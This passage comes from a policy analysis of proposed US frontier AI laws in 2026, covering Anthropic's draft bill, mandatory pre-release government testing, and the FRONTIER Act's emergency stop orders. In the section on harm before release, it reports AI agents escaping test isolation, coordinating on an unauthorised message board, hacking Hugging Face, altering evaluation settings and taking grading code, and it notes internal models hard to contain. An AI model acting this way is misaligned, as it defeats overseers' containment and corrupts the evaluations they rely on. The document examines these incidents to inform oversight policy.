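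The draft would also have made it hard for Commerce to block a model. Commerce would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

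Its preemption clause covered much the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act's and also exempted child-safety laws. It went further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI, said a law that displaces state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Under Anthropic's draft, Congress would have had to pass another law to strengthen the standards for evaluators.

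Hashim also liked the draft's provisions on developers' security, failures to contain a model, and AI systems that automate AI research, and thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in all three areas. He attributed the draft's weaknesses to Anthropic trying to protect itself from a capricious government. After the June export controls, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, but that does not explain why its evaluators should need no licence.

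### Anthropic's reply

An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft bill as "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wanted to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He defended the thresholds as taken from California law but agreed it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

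Cimino compared the court procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers, and added that it would not replace export controls. The claim about export controls is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account, in which the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Mowshowitz replied that in a workplace emergency the government can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer first, and that AI accidents may be impossible to undo. He wanted officials to be able to take a model down and argue about it afterwards, especially because an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

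On November 30 Amodei published an essay on principles for AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A week later he answered a critic in a long post, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). He said Anthropic would support mandatory tests and audits, evaluators working inside companies with access similar to an employee's, and federal rules that mainly set a minimum for the states. He took responsibility for the draft's mistakes, including overly broad preemption, but said he had not read it because it was not a major effort to get a bill passed. His explanation is plausible, but congressional offices could reasonably have taken a text from Anthropic as a statement of what it would accept.

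Amodei still defended going to court. He argued that an agency free to block any release has no need to follow a careful procedure and may approve too much, while one that must justify itself to a judge tends to be more rigorous. Secretary Lutnick's thinly explained letters in June lend this some support. But under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop a model immediately in an emergency. Any longer order would require written reasons, and the developer could challenge it in court. That would provide much of the discipline Amodei wants without leaving a dangerous model in use during the court case.

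## Proposals to require a government test before release

Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 would require developers to give the government their models to test. Two give the work to parts of Commerce, and the other two give it to the Energy Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). The FRONTIER Act relies on private assessors instead and would never require a developer to submit a model for government testing.

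### What the four proposals contain

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the oldest of the four proposals on September 29, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its developer's revenue. The Secretary of Energy would set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the programme needed, including code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million per day of violation.

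Doing badly in the tests would have no legal effect. A developer could take part, get a poor report and release the model the same day. It might not have to wait for the report, because the bill sets no time limit and does not require the programme to finish before release. The Secretary could argue that a company that leaves halfway through is no longer taking part, but judges might want clearer wording before imposing fines of $1 million a day.

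The programme would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Some of the listed incidents, such as threats to critical infrastructure, suit a laboratory test, but nobody can test a single model for a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The definition of loss of control is also so broad that it covers a chatbot that doesn't follow its operator's instruction to keep answers short. Because a bad result has no consequences under the programme, the main harm from these definitions would be muddled statistics.

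Within 360 days the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The tests would therefore serve partly as research for a later law. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, criticises it for providing no new funding and for amounting to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would turn into active regulation. MIRI, a nonprofit that works to prevent an AI catastrophe, supports the bill for a similar reason in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), as a foundation on which the government could build. The bill has not advanced since its introduction, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

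The Secretary of Energy could propose a different trigger, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution. The computing threshold could therefore go out of date, as it could under the FRONTIER Act. An earlier bill, the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would at least have required Commerce to recommend any needed changes every two years, based on models' dangerous capabilities.

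*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on September 18, 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release. The agency would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Executive Order 14409 already lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered, but only for hacking, and developers can decline to take part. The bill would make participation mandatory and add subjects in which the NSA has much less experience.

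Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles on October 7, 2026, without legislative text. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that, under the principles, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, and the government and private groups would test models continuously. A committee aide suggested dividing the work by subject. National security experts might test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, and private testers might check whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

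Cantwell's plan is vague, but it may have the best prospects of the four. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which puts her in line to chair the committee, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Her position has hardened since earlier in 2026, when she co-sponsored a bill under which NIST's AI center would write only voluntary testing standards.

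The fourth proposal comes from OpenAI, which the law would cover. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

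OpenAI would start the requirement only "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". That condition is sensible, but the blueprint doesn't specify who would decide when CAISI is ready. A president who disliked the mandate could prevent it from ever taking effect by keeping the center short of staff.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Gottheimer–Lawler bill | Cantwell framework | OpenAI blueprint |
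|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Energy Department | NSA | NIST for standards; government and private testers | CAISI |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations | The most powerful models | Frontier models under NIST's standards | The most capable models, once CAISI is ready |
| Access required | Code, data, weights and other details on request | Full access | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Time limit | None | Not reported | None; testing is continuous | A statutory deadline, after which release may go ahead |
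| Effect of a bad result | No legal effect; the developer gets a report | Not reported | Undecided | The developer may release but must publish the findings and its response |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day for not taking part | Not reported | Undecided; may be civil or criminal | "Enforceable consequences", without amounts |

### Whether a model has to pass

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint and calls a CAISI without the power to block a release "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". This would still be useful, because officials would learn about a dangerous ability before criminals did and could warn hospitals or software makers. A developer would also have to explain in public why it had ignored a warning. For most risks this may be enough, as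 Khan accepts, but neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

Other proposals would allow a release to be blocked based on test results. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wanted developers of the most advanced systems to prove that a system was fit for release, and wanted auditors to have the power to prohibit the release. Anthropic's June framework would have private bodies do the testing but let a government agency block or withdraw a model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the four areas the framework's tests would cover: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that fines would depend on a company's global revenue,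 which would hurt a large developer more than a fixed sum would.

If models had to pass a test before release, someone would have to certify them as safe. An honest tester could rarely do so, because failing to get a model to do something dangerous is only weak evidence that it can't. The agency would probably approve models on little evidence or hold up nearly all of them. A compulsory test with a separate power to stop a release seems better for now, because officials would then have to show a danger instead of certifying that there is none.

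### What happens when the government is late

OpenAI's deadline protects developers from waiting indefinitely for CAISI to finish a test, but it also allows a model to go on sale untested because CAISI is busy. Khan objects to "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission".

Some arithmetic suggests how often this might happen. Suppose CAISI has two teams, and each needs 30 days to test a model. Together they can test about 24 models a year, and developers submit 20. That looks like enough, but submissions won't arrive evenly. If they came at random, the number in a 30-day period would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20 × 30/365 ≈ 1.64. The chance of three or more would be

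1 − e^(−1.64) × (1 + 1.64 + 1.64²/2) ≈ 23%.

Whenever three models arrive within 30 days, both teams are still busy when the third comes in, so its test misses a 30-day deadline. The real figure would probably be higher, since developers often time their releases to respond to a rival's.

Congress has tried automatic permission before. Under the drug law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Doctors in Europe then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company had to wait for the FDA's approval. It made a similar change for new industrial chemicals in 2016,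 after four decades in which a company could go ahead if the Environmental Protection Agency did nothing for 90 days.

Under merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can demand more information, which extends the wait until after the companies supply it. Khan suggests a similar limited extension for AI instead of automatic approval. CAISI might get one extra 30-day period if it explained in writing what it still had to test. The review period should also start only when the testers have working access, because otherwise a developer could use up the time by handing the model over slowly.

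### A published standard or a judgment each time

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that the federal government set binding standards for each developer's safety framework and revise them in cycles as industry practice improves. Cantwell's plan also starts with standards. By contrast, officials reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without a published standard. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI rejects "an undefined federal process" and asks for a consistent, repeatable one.

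A standard could let developers plan for the test without revealing its questions. For example, it could say that if a model without safeguards completes an attack on a simulated company network even once, the public version's safeguards must resist 300 varied attempts by skilled testers to bypass them. If all 300 attempts failed, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that similar attempts succeed less than about 1% of the time.

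Binding standards are slow to change, however. Khan points out that an agency revising them normally has to take public comments and give reasons. Judging each model individually lets officials respond to unforeseen dangers, but also lets them treat similar models differently. The law could fix the procedure and the general criteria while letting testers add new tasks, provided they explained afterwards why any new task had mattered.

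### New versions and open weights

Developers update their models often, and a law that required a full test of every version would overwhelm any testing office. OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for retesting but does not propose any. A threshold based on a rise in test scores could trigger unnecessary retests because scores are noisy. For example, a five-point threshold would have forced a retest of an unchanged Claude in late 2024.

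Weakening a model's safeguards can also make it more dangerous, even if the model itself is unchanged. A workable rule might require a short automated test of every significant version, and a full test after substantial extra training, a clear improvement on the short test, or any loosening of safeguards.

Open-weight models need separate treatment because nobody can recall them after release. Before release, testers should remove the safeguards and train the model further, as its users might, which takes longer than testing a hosted product. The case for requiring a model to pass the test is also stronger, because release is the government's last chance to keep the model from the public.

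The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts publishing a system openly as deployment, and Cantwell wants NIST's standards to address open models. Neither the bill nor the standards could do much about a Chinese developer that publishes weights from China. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese open-weight models, according to Mills, and OpenAI proposes keeping all unevaluated frontier systems off government computers. Those rules would protect the agencies but wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading the models.

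### Reasons to make testing compulsory

A voluntary scheme covers only the developers that agree to it. Meta had no agreement with CAISI in May 2026, and any of the five companies that did could leave. A mandate would also cover a future developer that cared less about its reputation, whose models would probably need testing most.

A required test would also treat developers more equally. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back a public release for 13 days and two Anthropic models were unavailable for 18, and neither company had a published standard to meet. Optional testing also puts a careful company behind a careless rival that skips the wait. A law that imposed the same wait on both would remove that disadvantage.

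The third benefit is earlier warning. If the government learned in March that a model due in April could break into a common type of server, software makers would have a few weeks to fix the flaws. A voluntary test can also provide this warning, but only if the developer submits the model early, which officials have reportedly discouraged under the current framework.

At a June hearing on telecommunications, a witness named Ramzanali argued that no other field addresses large safety and national security concerns with paperwork, according to a transcript from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). This overstates the contrast, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles, though they must meet binding standards. Cantwell wants the government to do the testing because the national laboratories and other agencies have the experts in nuclear weapons, biology and hacking, according to the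 Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. The same reasoning helps explain why the Hawley–Blumenthal bill names the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

Khan also makes a practical argument for government testers. Licensed private assessors are useful when there are too many products for officials to assess, but there are only about five frontier developers. Training a small government team might be quicker than creating an industry of assessors, and the team would not depend on the developers for its income.

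### Reasons not to

The most common complaint about these proposals is delay. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks" and fears that a bloated bureaucracy would make America lose the AI race. A one-month delay is long when rivals overtake one another every few months, and it also keeps better tools from people who defend computer networks.

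The effect on the race with China is easy to exaggerate, though. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. A 30-day test would shorten that lead by about an eighth for products on sale. The loss would not grow with each new model, because a developer can train the next one while the government tests the last. Developers could also run their own final tests during the same 30 days, as long as they sent the government any important changes.

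Some critics suspect the companies' motives. When Amodei called for mandatory tests in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Khan likewise compares the test to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. The test need not cost the startup much, however. The government could pay for it, and a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations can also afford a few engineers to help the testers.

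Incumbents could gain more from helping to write the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with frontier developers on its methods for measuring AI-driven AI research, and Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but it could publish its methods, have outsiders check them and leave the final decision to its own staff.

A more serious worry is that an official who can hold up a release worth billions of dollars can ask for favours, and the company has strong reason to agree quietly. Carvao would accept testing before release if it were narrow, expert-led and fast, but considers it risky without statutory limits, clear standards, a right of appeal and protection from political interference. Under OpenAI's proposal, officials would have little leverage because CAISI could not block a model or delay it past the deadline.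 The government already has more leverage through export controls, and a mandatory test would not remove that leverage. A law could still reduce the pressure by stating what a developer has to do and when its duty ends.

Khan notes that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself, two of the main dangers in OpenAI's blueprint. This is a strong argument against requiring models to pass a test before release, but a much weaker one against requiring the test itself, which would give researchers models and data they now lack. A compulsory test could still create false confidence, especially if a developer advertised its model as government-tested, so every public report should list the dangers that testers did not examine.

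A mandate could also make a model's weights easier to steal. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department demand a copy of the weights, and each extra copy gives foreign spies another target. Testers can do most of their work through the developer's servers. They need the weights mainly to check how easily someone could retrain a stolen or open model, and they could do that on the developer's premises.

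### How far drugs and aircraft are good models

People who want approval before release often cite drugs as an example, and Amodei has cited aircraft. Companies in both industries can operate under strict testing, but their products differ from AI models in important ways.

A drug does not change after its trial, and the patients in the trial resemble the people who will take it later. Even so, a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that affects one in 10,000, so the FDA keeps collecting reports after approval and can withdraw a drug. An AI model changes every few weeks, and its most dangerous users are actively looking for uses that the testers missed. Regulators also do not need proof that a model works. The FDA demands evidence that a drug is effective because patients cannot easily judge that for themselves, but a company that buys a poor coding model soon notices that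 it works badly.

Aircraft certification is a better match, though it supports something other than a final test before release. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance, a failure that would destroy a large airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights could not show this because, by the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft.

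Engineers calculate the risk instead. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation works because engineers know how the parts fail and can keep them independent. Nobody can yet do this for a model's behaviour, but engineers can do a little of it for the defences around the model, for example by checking whether the monitoring still works after an agent has broken out of its container. This is a reason to inspect a developer's systems as well as its finished model.

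Aviation also shows the risks of self-certification and of design changes that regulators miss. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a design it had first certified in 1967, and it let Boeing employees do much of the checking. During development, Boeing made the plane's flight-control software more powerful, and some of the responsible FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. At the June hearing, Cantwell said that self-certification "certainly hasn't worked out in aviation".

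Both industries also have rules that apply before a product goes on sale. A drug company must notify the FDA and wait 30 days before its first trial on people, and the agency can stop the trial. A new aircraft needs an experimental certificate before its first test flight. The AI proposals mostly lack an equivalent, and events in 2026 made that gap look dangerous.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

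METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how the evaluation scored them, and less by stealing the answers. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of another episode on July 19, in which five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

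The attack happened during the kind of test that a developer runs to learn whether a model is safe to release. It did not depend on a release, so a government test at the end of development could easily have come too late. A mandate would also create more such tests, some with the safeguards switched off. Government testers have already had a milder version of the same problem, when AISI found that its own agents had acted against real people and organisations. Any law that requires tests should therefore also require proper containment, with the grading system on machines that the agents cannot reach.

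A second problem is models that stay inside the company. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

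These are employees' judgments, which outsiders cannot check. If the judgments are even roughly right, a test required only before release would miss the most dangerous models and might encourage companies to keep them internal. A developer could use its best model for research and to help train a weaker one, then submit only the weaker one for testing. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

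The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers unreleased models better than its sponsors' emphasis on release suggests. A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run, and its duty to take part in the testing program and hand over materials does not depend on deployment. The Secretary could apparently demand the weights of a model that only employees use, and fine the company for refusing. The company might argue that an internal model is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", but courts usually read that phrase broadly, and a model that writes code for products on sale would probably qualify.

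For internal models, OpenAI's blueprint relies instead on periodic assessments by private bodies that CAISI has certified. These bodies would review powerful internal deployments, security and monitoring, and report to CAISI. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes an August bill that would give federal evaluators more information about whether models can do AI research on their own. The June draft on which the FRONTIER Act is based would have required developers' frameworks to cover decisions about internal as well as external use, according to Rep. Trahan's office. The government would learn more under these measures, but none of them would require a developer to wait for a government test before using a new model.

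### Where a test would have to fall

There are several points at which the law could require one, and they suit different checks.

| Point in development | What testers could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security and containment plans | There is no model to test |
| During training | How quickly dangerous abilities grow | Later training may bring out abilities that an unfinished model does not show |
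| Before wide internal use | Hacking, deception and behaviour as an agent | A long test would hold up the developer's research |
| Before public release | The finished model and its safeguards | Staff may have used the model for months |
| After release | Real misuse, updates and new tools | Harm may already have happened |

Testing a model during training need not interrupt the training, because testers can use a saved copy. Suppose the law required a short test at 10^26 operations and another each time the total doubled. A run of 8 × 10^26 operations that took 120 days at a steady speed would be tested on days 15, 30, 60 and 120. The last two tests would be 60 days apart, which is a long time if abilities are growing fast, so the law might also need to set a maximum interval between tests.

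If Congress could add only one test, the best time would probably be just before a company puts the model into wide internal use. By then the model can act as an agent, but the company has not yet given it much access. The law would have to define "wide", perhaps as running more than 100 copies at once, or letting any copy reach the internet or change code that other people rely on. A 30-day wait would seriously disrupt a developer's work, because its researchers could not use the model. A standard set of tests that took two or three days would be more realistic, with the full test still to come before release.

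Even that might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because a developer may test a model's hacking ability before giving it to most of its staff. An inspection of the test environment would have been more likely to prevent it. Before the agents were put in the environment, people from outside the project could have tried to break out of it and checked whether one agent could leave messages for another. Inspectors would not need to predict what a new model can do, and they could use methods that security testers already know. The government would still need to know that an evaluation was coming. The FRONTIER Act's registration form would not include that information, so Congress would also need to require developers to notify the government before the first dangerous test.

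## Orders to stop or restrict a model

If a test or inspection reveals a serious danger, someone needs the power to act on it. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model in an emergency, regardless of the developer's tier.

### From provisional order to final order

Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the process would have five steps:

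1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that developing, deploying or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.
2. The Secretary notifies the developer and gives it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can skip this step by explaining why in writing, but must offer a chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.
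3. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
4. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must share the information behind the order, show that "adequate evidence" supports it, and decide within 30 days of the request.
5. The Secretary makes a full written finding, with facts and reasons, and issues a final order lasting 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

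Every order must describe the source of the danger, any fix the developer could make to remove it, and the criteria for lifting the restrictions. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the criteria or the danger passes, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. Secretary Lutnick's June letters to Anthropic included much less than this.

Some of the protections are weaker than they look. The bill sets no minimum period of notice, so an hour's warning might be enough. It also does not define "adequate evidence." In federal contracting, where agencies need adequate evidence to suspend a contractor, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That standard seems right for a 45-day order, but it is low for one that the Secretary can renew indefinitely.

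### The deadlines

A developer that receives a provisional order on day 0 has until day 10 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on day 10, the Secretary has until day 40 to decide. The order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. If the Secretary decides on day 40, the order lapses on day 45, because seven days after the decision would be day 47.

The Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding the hearing and before the provisional order lapses. If the decision comes on day 40, the Secretary has five days left to issue the final order.

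An earlier request changes the dates. The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision or on day 45, whichever comes first. The table assumes that the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide.

| Developer asks for a hearing | Decision due | Provisional order lapses | Time left for a final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 38 | 7 days |
| Day 5 | Day 35 | Day 42 | 7 days |
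| Day 8 | Day 38 | Day 45 | 7 days |
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 45 | 5 days |
| Never | No hearing | Day 45 | Any time after day 10 |

If a developer asks on day 1, the provisional order ends as much as a week sooner, but the developer has less time to prepare its case. A developer that never asks could face a final order on day 11.

If the Secretary has not decided the case by day 45, the provisional order lapses and no final order can replace it. A second provisional order would need materially different facts. This gives the Secretary a strong reason to decide on time, but a missed deadline could put a dangerous model back in use.

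A provisional order and a final order would together last at most 135 days, or 225 days with one renewal. Even 135 days could take up most of a model's commercial life.

### What an order can cover

An order could halt the training of a model or stop a company's own staff from using it. The Secretary could also issue a much narrower order, such as one that lets employees use a model offline but not with internet access, or one that allows a release only with a particular safeguard. In June, for example, an order restricting only hacking requests might have addressed the government's concern without affecting most of Anthropic's customers.

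Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model, including compressed copies, and later models trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs or weights. Developers often use one model to generate training material for the next, so an order against a single model could delay a company's whole research programme. But without this rule, a developer could avoid an order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

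The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A cloud company that hosts the model would probably have to comply. The order would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who has already downloaded the weights, or a rival that had trained its own model on the restricted model's answers. The Secretary would have to issue a separate order against the rival, and could do so only if the rival was a frontier developer.

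### Publication, courts and penalties

The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Provisional orders would not have to be public. Four congressional committees would receive a copy within three days, but customers might know only that a product was no longer available.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. If the Secretary lifted a provisional order after 18 days, the length of the June controls, no judge would examine the evidence. Congress could close this gap by allowing a quick court hearing when the Secretary has acted without notice.

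A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have ten days to set a schedule but no deadline for ruling. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. These rules favour the government, though less than export control law does. Anthropic's draft bill favours developers much more, because Commerce would have to persuade a judge before blocking anything.

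Each violation of an order could cost $10 million, and each day counts separately, so 45 days of disobedience could cost $450 million. A developer that only just qualified as very large, with $5 billion of revenue in three years, would earn about $4.6 million a day and so would lose money by disobeying. A company earning $100 million a day might not lose money. The criminal penalties matter more in that case, because anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years, which few executives would risk for a product launch.

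### The only route for federal action

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction imposed on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. *Congress moves at tech pace* guesses that the sponsors wanted to take back some control from the executive branch and keep the Pentagon out.

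The clause would probably not have barred the June letter, even though the letter restricted both the deployment and the internal use of Anthropic's models. The clause applies only if an official acts at least in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. Anthropic could have argued that officials really feared a cyberattack causing over $1 billion of damage. But it would then have had to tell a court that the government saw an imminent catastrophe in its product, while assuring customers that the flaw was minor. Lutnick had also given so few reasons that a judge would have had little basis for a decision.

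This creates a bad incentive. A Secretary with strong evidence of a coming catastrophe would have to hold hearings and meet deadlines, while one with a vaguer worry about foreign spies could send another export letter and face almost no review. Congress could fix this by requiring the same procedure for any export control on access to a named frontier model, without changing the controls on sending weights abroad.

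The clause may be too broad in another way. Suppose the FBI got a warrant to seize a developer's servers while a model was attacking hospitals. The seizure would restrict the developer's internal use of the model because of a catastrophic risk, so the clause, read literally, would make the seizure unenforceable. An exception for criminal investigations and for stopping an attack in progress would help. The FBI, the Pentagon and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, might all respond to such an attack, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill has no rules for coordinating them with Commerce.

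Congress can probably limit the president in this way. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. A president might still claim a constitutional power to repel an actual attack, and a court would be unlikely to intervene in time.

The clause does not bind the states, and the bill's preemption clause does not clearly cover stop orders, so a state could perhaps create its own shutdown power. California has shown interest. A November 23 Bureau of AI blog post, *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, describes state recommendations that would allow emergency shutdowns.

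### Whether "imminent" is workable

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be close, but the harm could be years away. A court might instead expect the harm to be close, since that is what people usually mean by "imminent".

The difference matters most for biological weapons. A model might give someone useful instructions in an afternoon, but making the weapon could take a year. If the Secretary had to wait until the attack was near, stopping the model would not prevent it, because the attacker would already have the instructions. The literal reading avoids that problem, but it would let the Secretary stop almost any model that posed a material catastrophic risk, so the word "imminent" would hardly limit the power.

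A better test would be whether waiting for the ordinary process would make the harm impossible to prevent. It would cover the biological example and a developer about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, but not a slow-growing problem that the next audit could deal with.

The bill also does not specify how likely the catastrophe has to be. Suppose a 45-day suspension would cost a developer and its customers $2 billion, and an attack would cost $50 billion. The suspension is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than 2/50, or four percentage points. In 24 out of 25 suspensions at that threshold, the attack would not have happened anyway. Those suspensions would look like mistakes, so most officials would probably wait for more certainty than these numbers justify.

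The provisional order makes this problem easier to manage because the Secretary can act on a preliminary view and gather evidence over the following weeks. The bill would give Commerce no subpoena power, but a developer whose model is suspended has good reason to hand over records that might clear it, unlike the fictional Wexcombe, which could decline to answer questions.

The bill handles technical evidence less well. Before making the finding needed for a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the department has published. If the department has published none, the Secretary doesn't have to prepare an assessment, which gives the Secretary a reason to leave the standard vague. Congress should require Commerce to publish methods for each kind of catastrophic risk and keep them current. Bureau of AI also raises the practical question of whether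 anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. A developer that first tries to shut down thousands of agents during an emergency may miss some.

### One Cabinet officer

Giving one person the power to stop or restrict a model allows fast decisions and lets Congress and the public know whom to blame. But the Secretary of Commerce promotes American business and can be fired by the president at any time, so the Secretary might be slower to stop a favoured company than an unpopular one.

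The bill has few internal checks against this. The only official the Secretary must consult is one the Secretary appoints. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates that official's post. The Secretary also decides the developer's appeal and can choose the officer who conducts the hearing.

The greater danger may be that the Secretary fails to act. A licensed independent verification organization must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only about five companies would have to retain one. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that nothing obliges the Secretary to act on what Commerce learns. The bill doesn't require a reply to a referral. Requiring a written answer within a few days, with a copy to Congress, would make warnings harder for the Secretary to ignore.

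A group of officials can act quickly. In March 2023, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Treasury Secretary all had to approve the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors, and they did so over a weekend. Congress could let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order alone but require a second official, from outside the department, to agree to a final one. A July 2026 bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which could be a starting point for shared decisions (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

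### The Homeland Security shutdown bill

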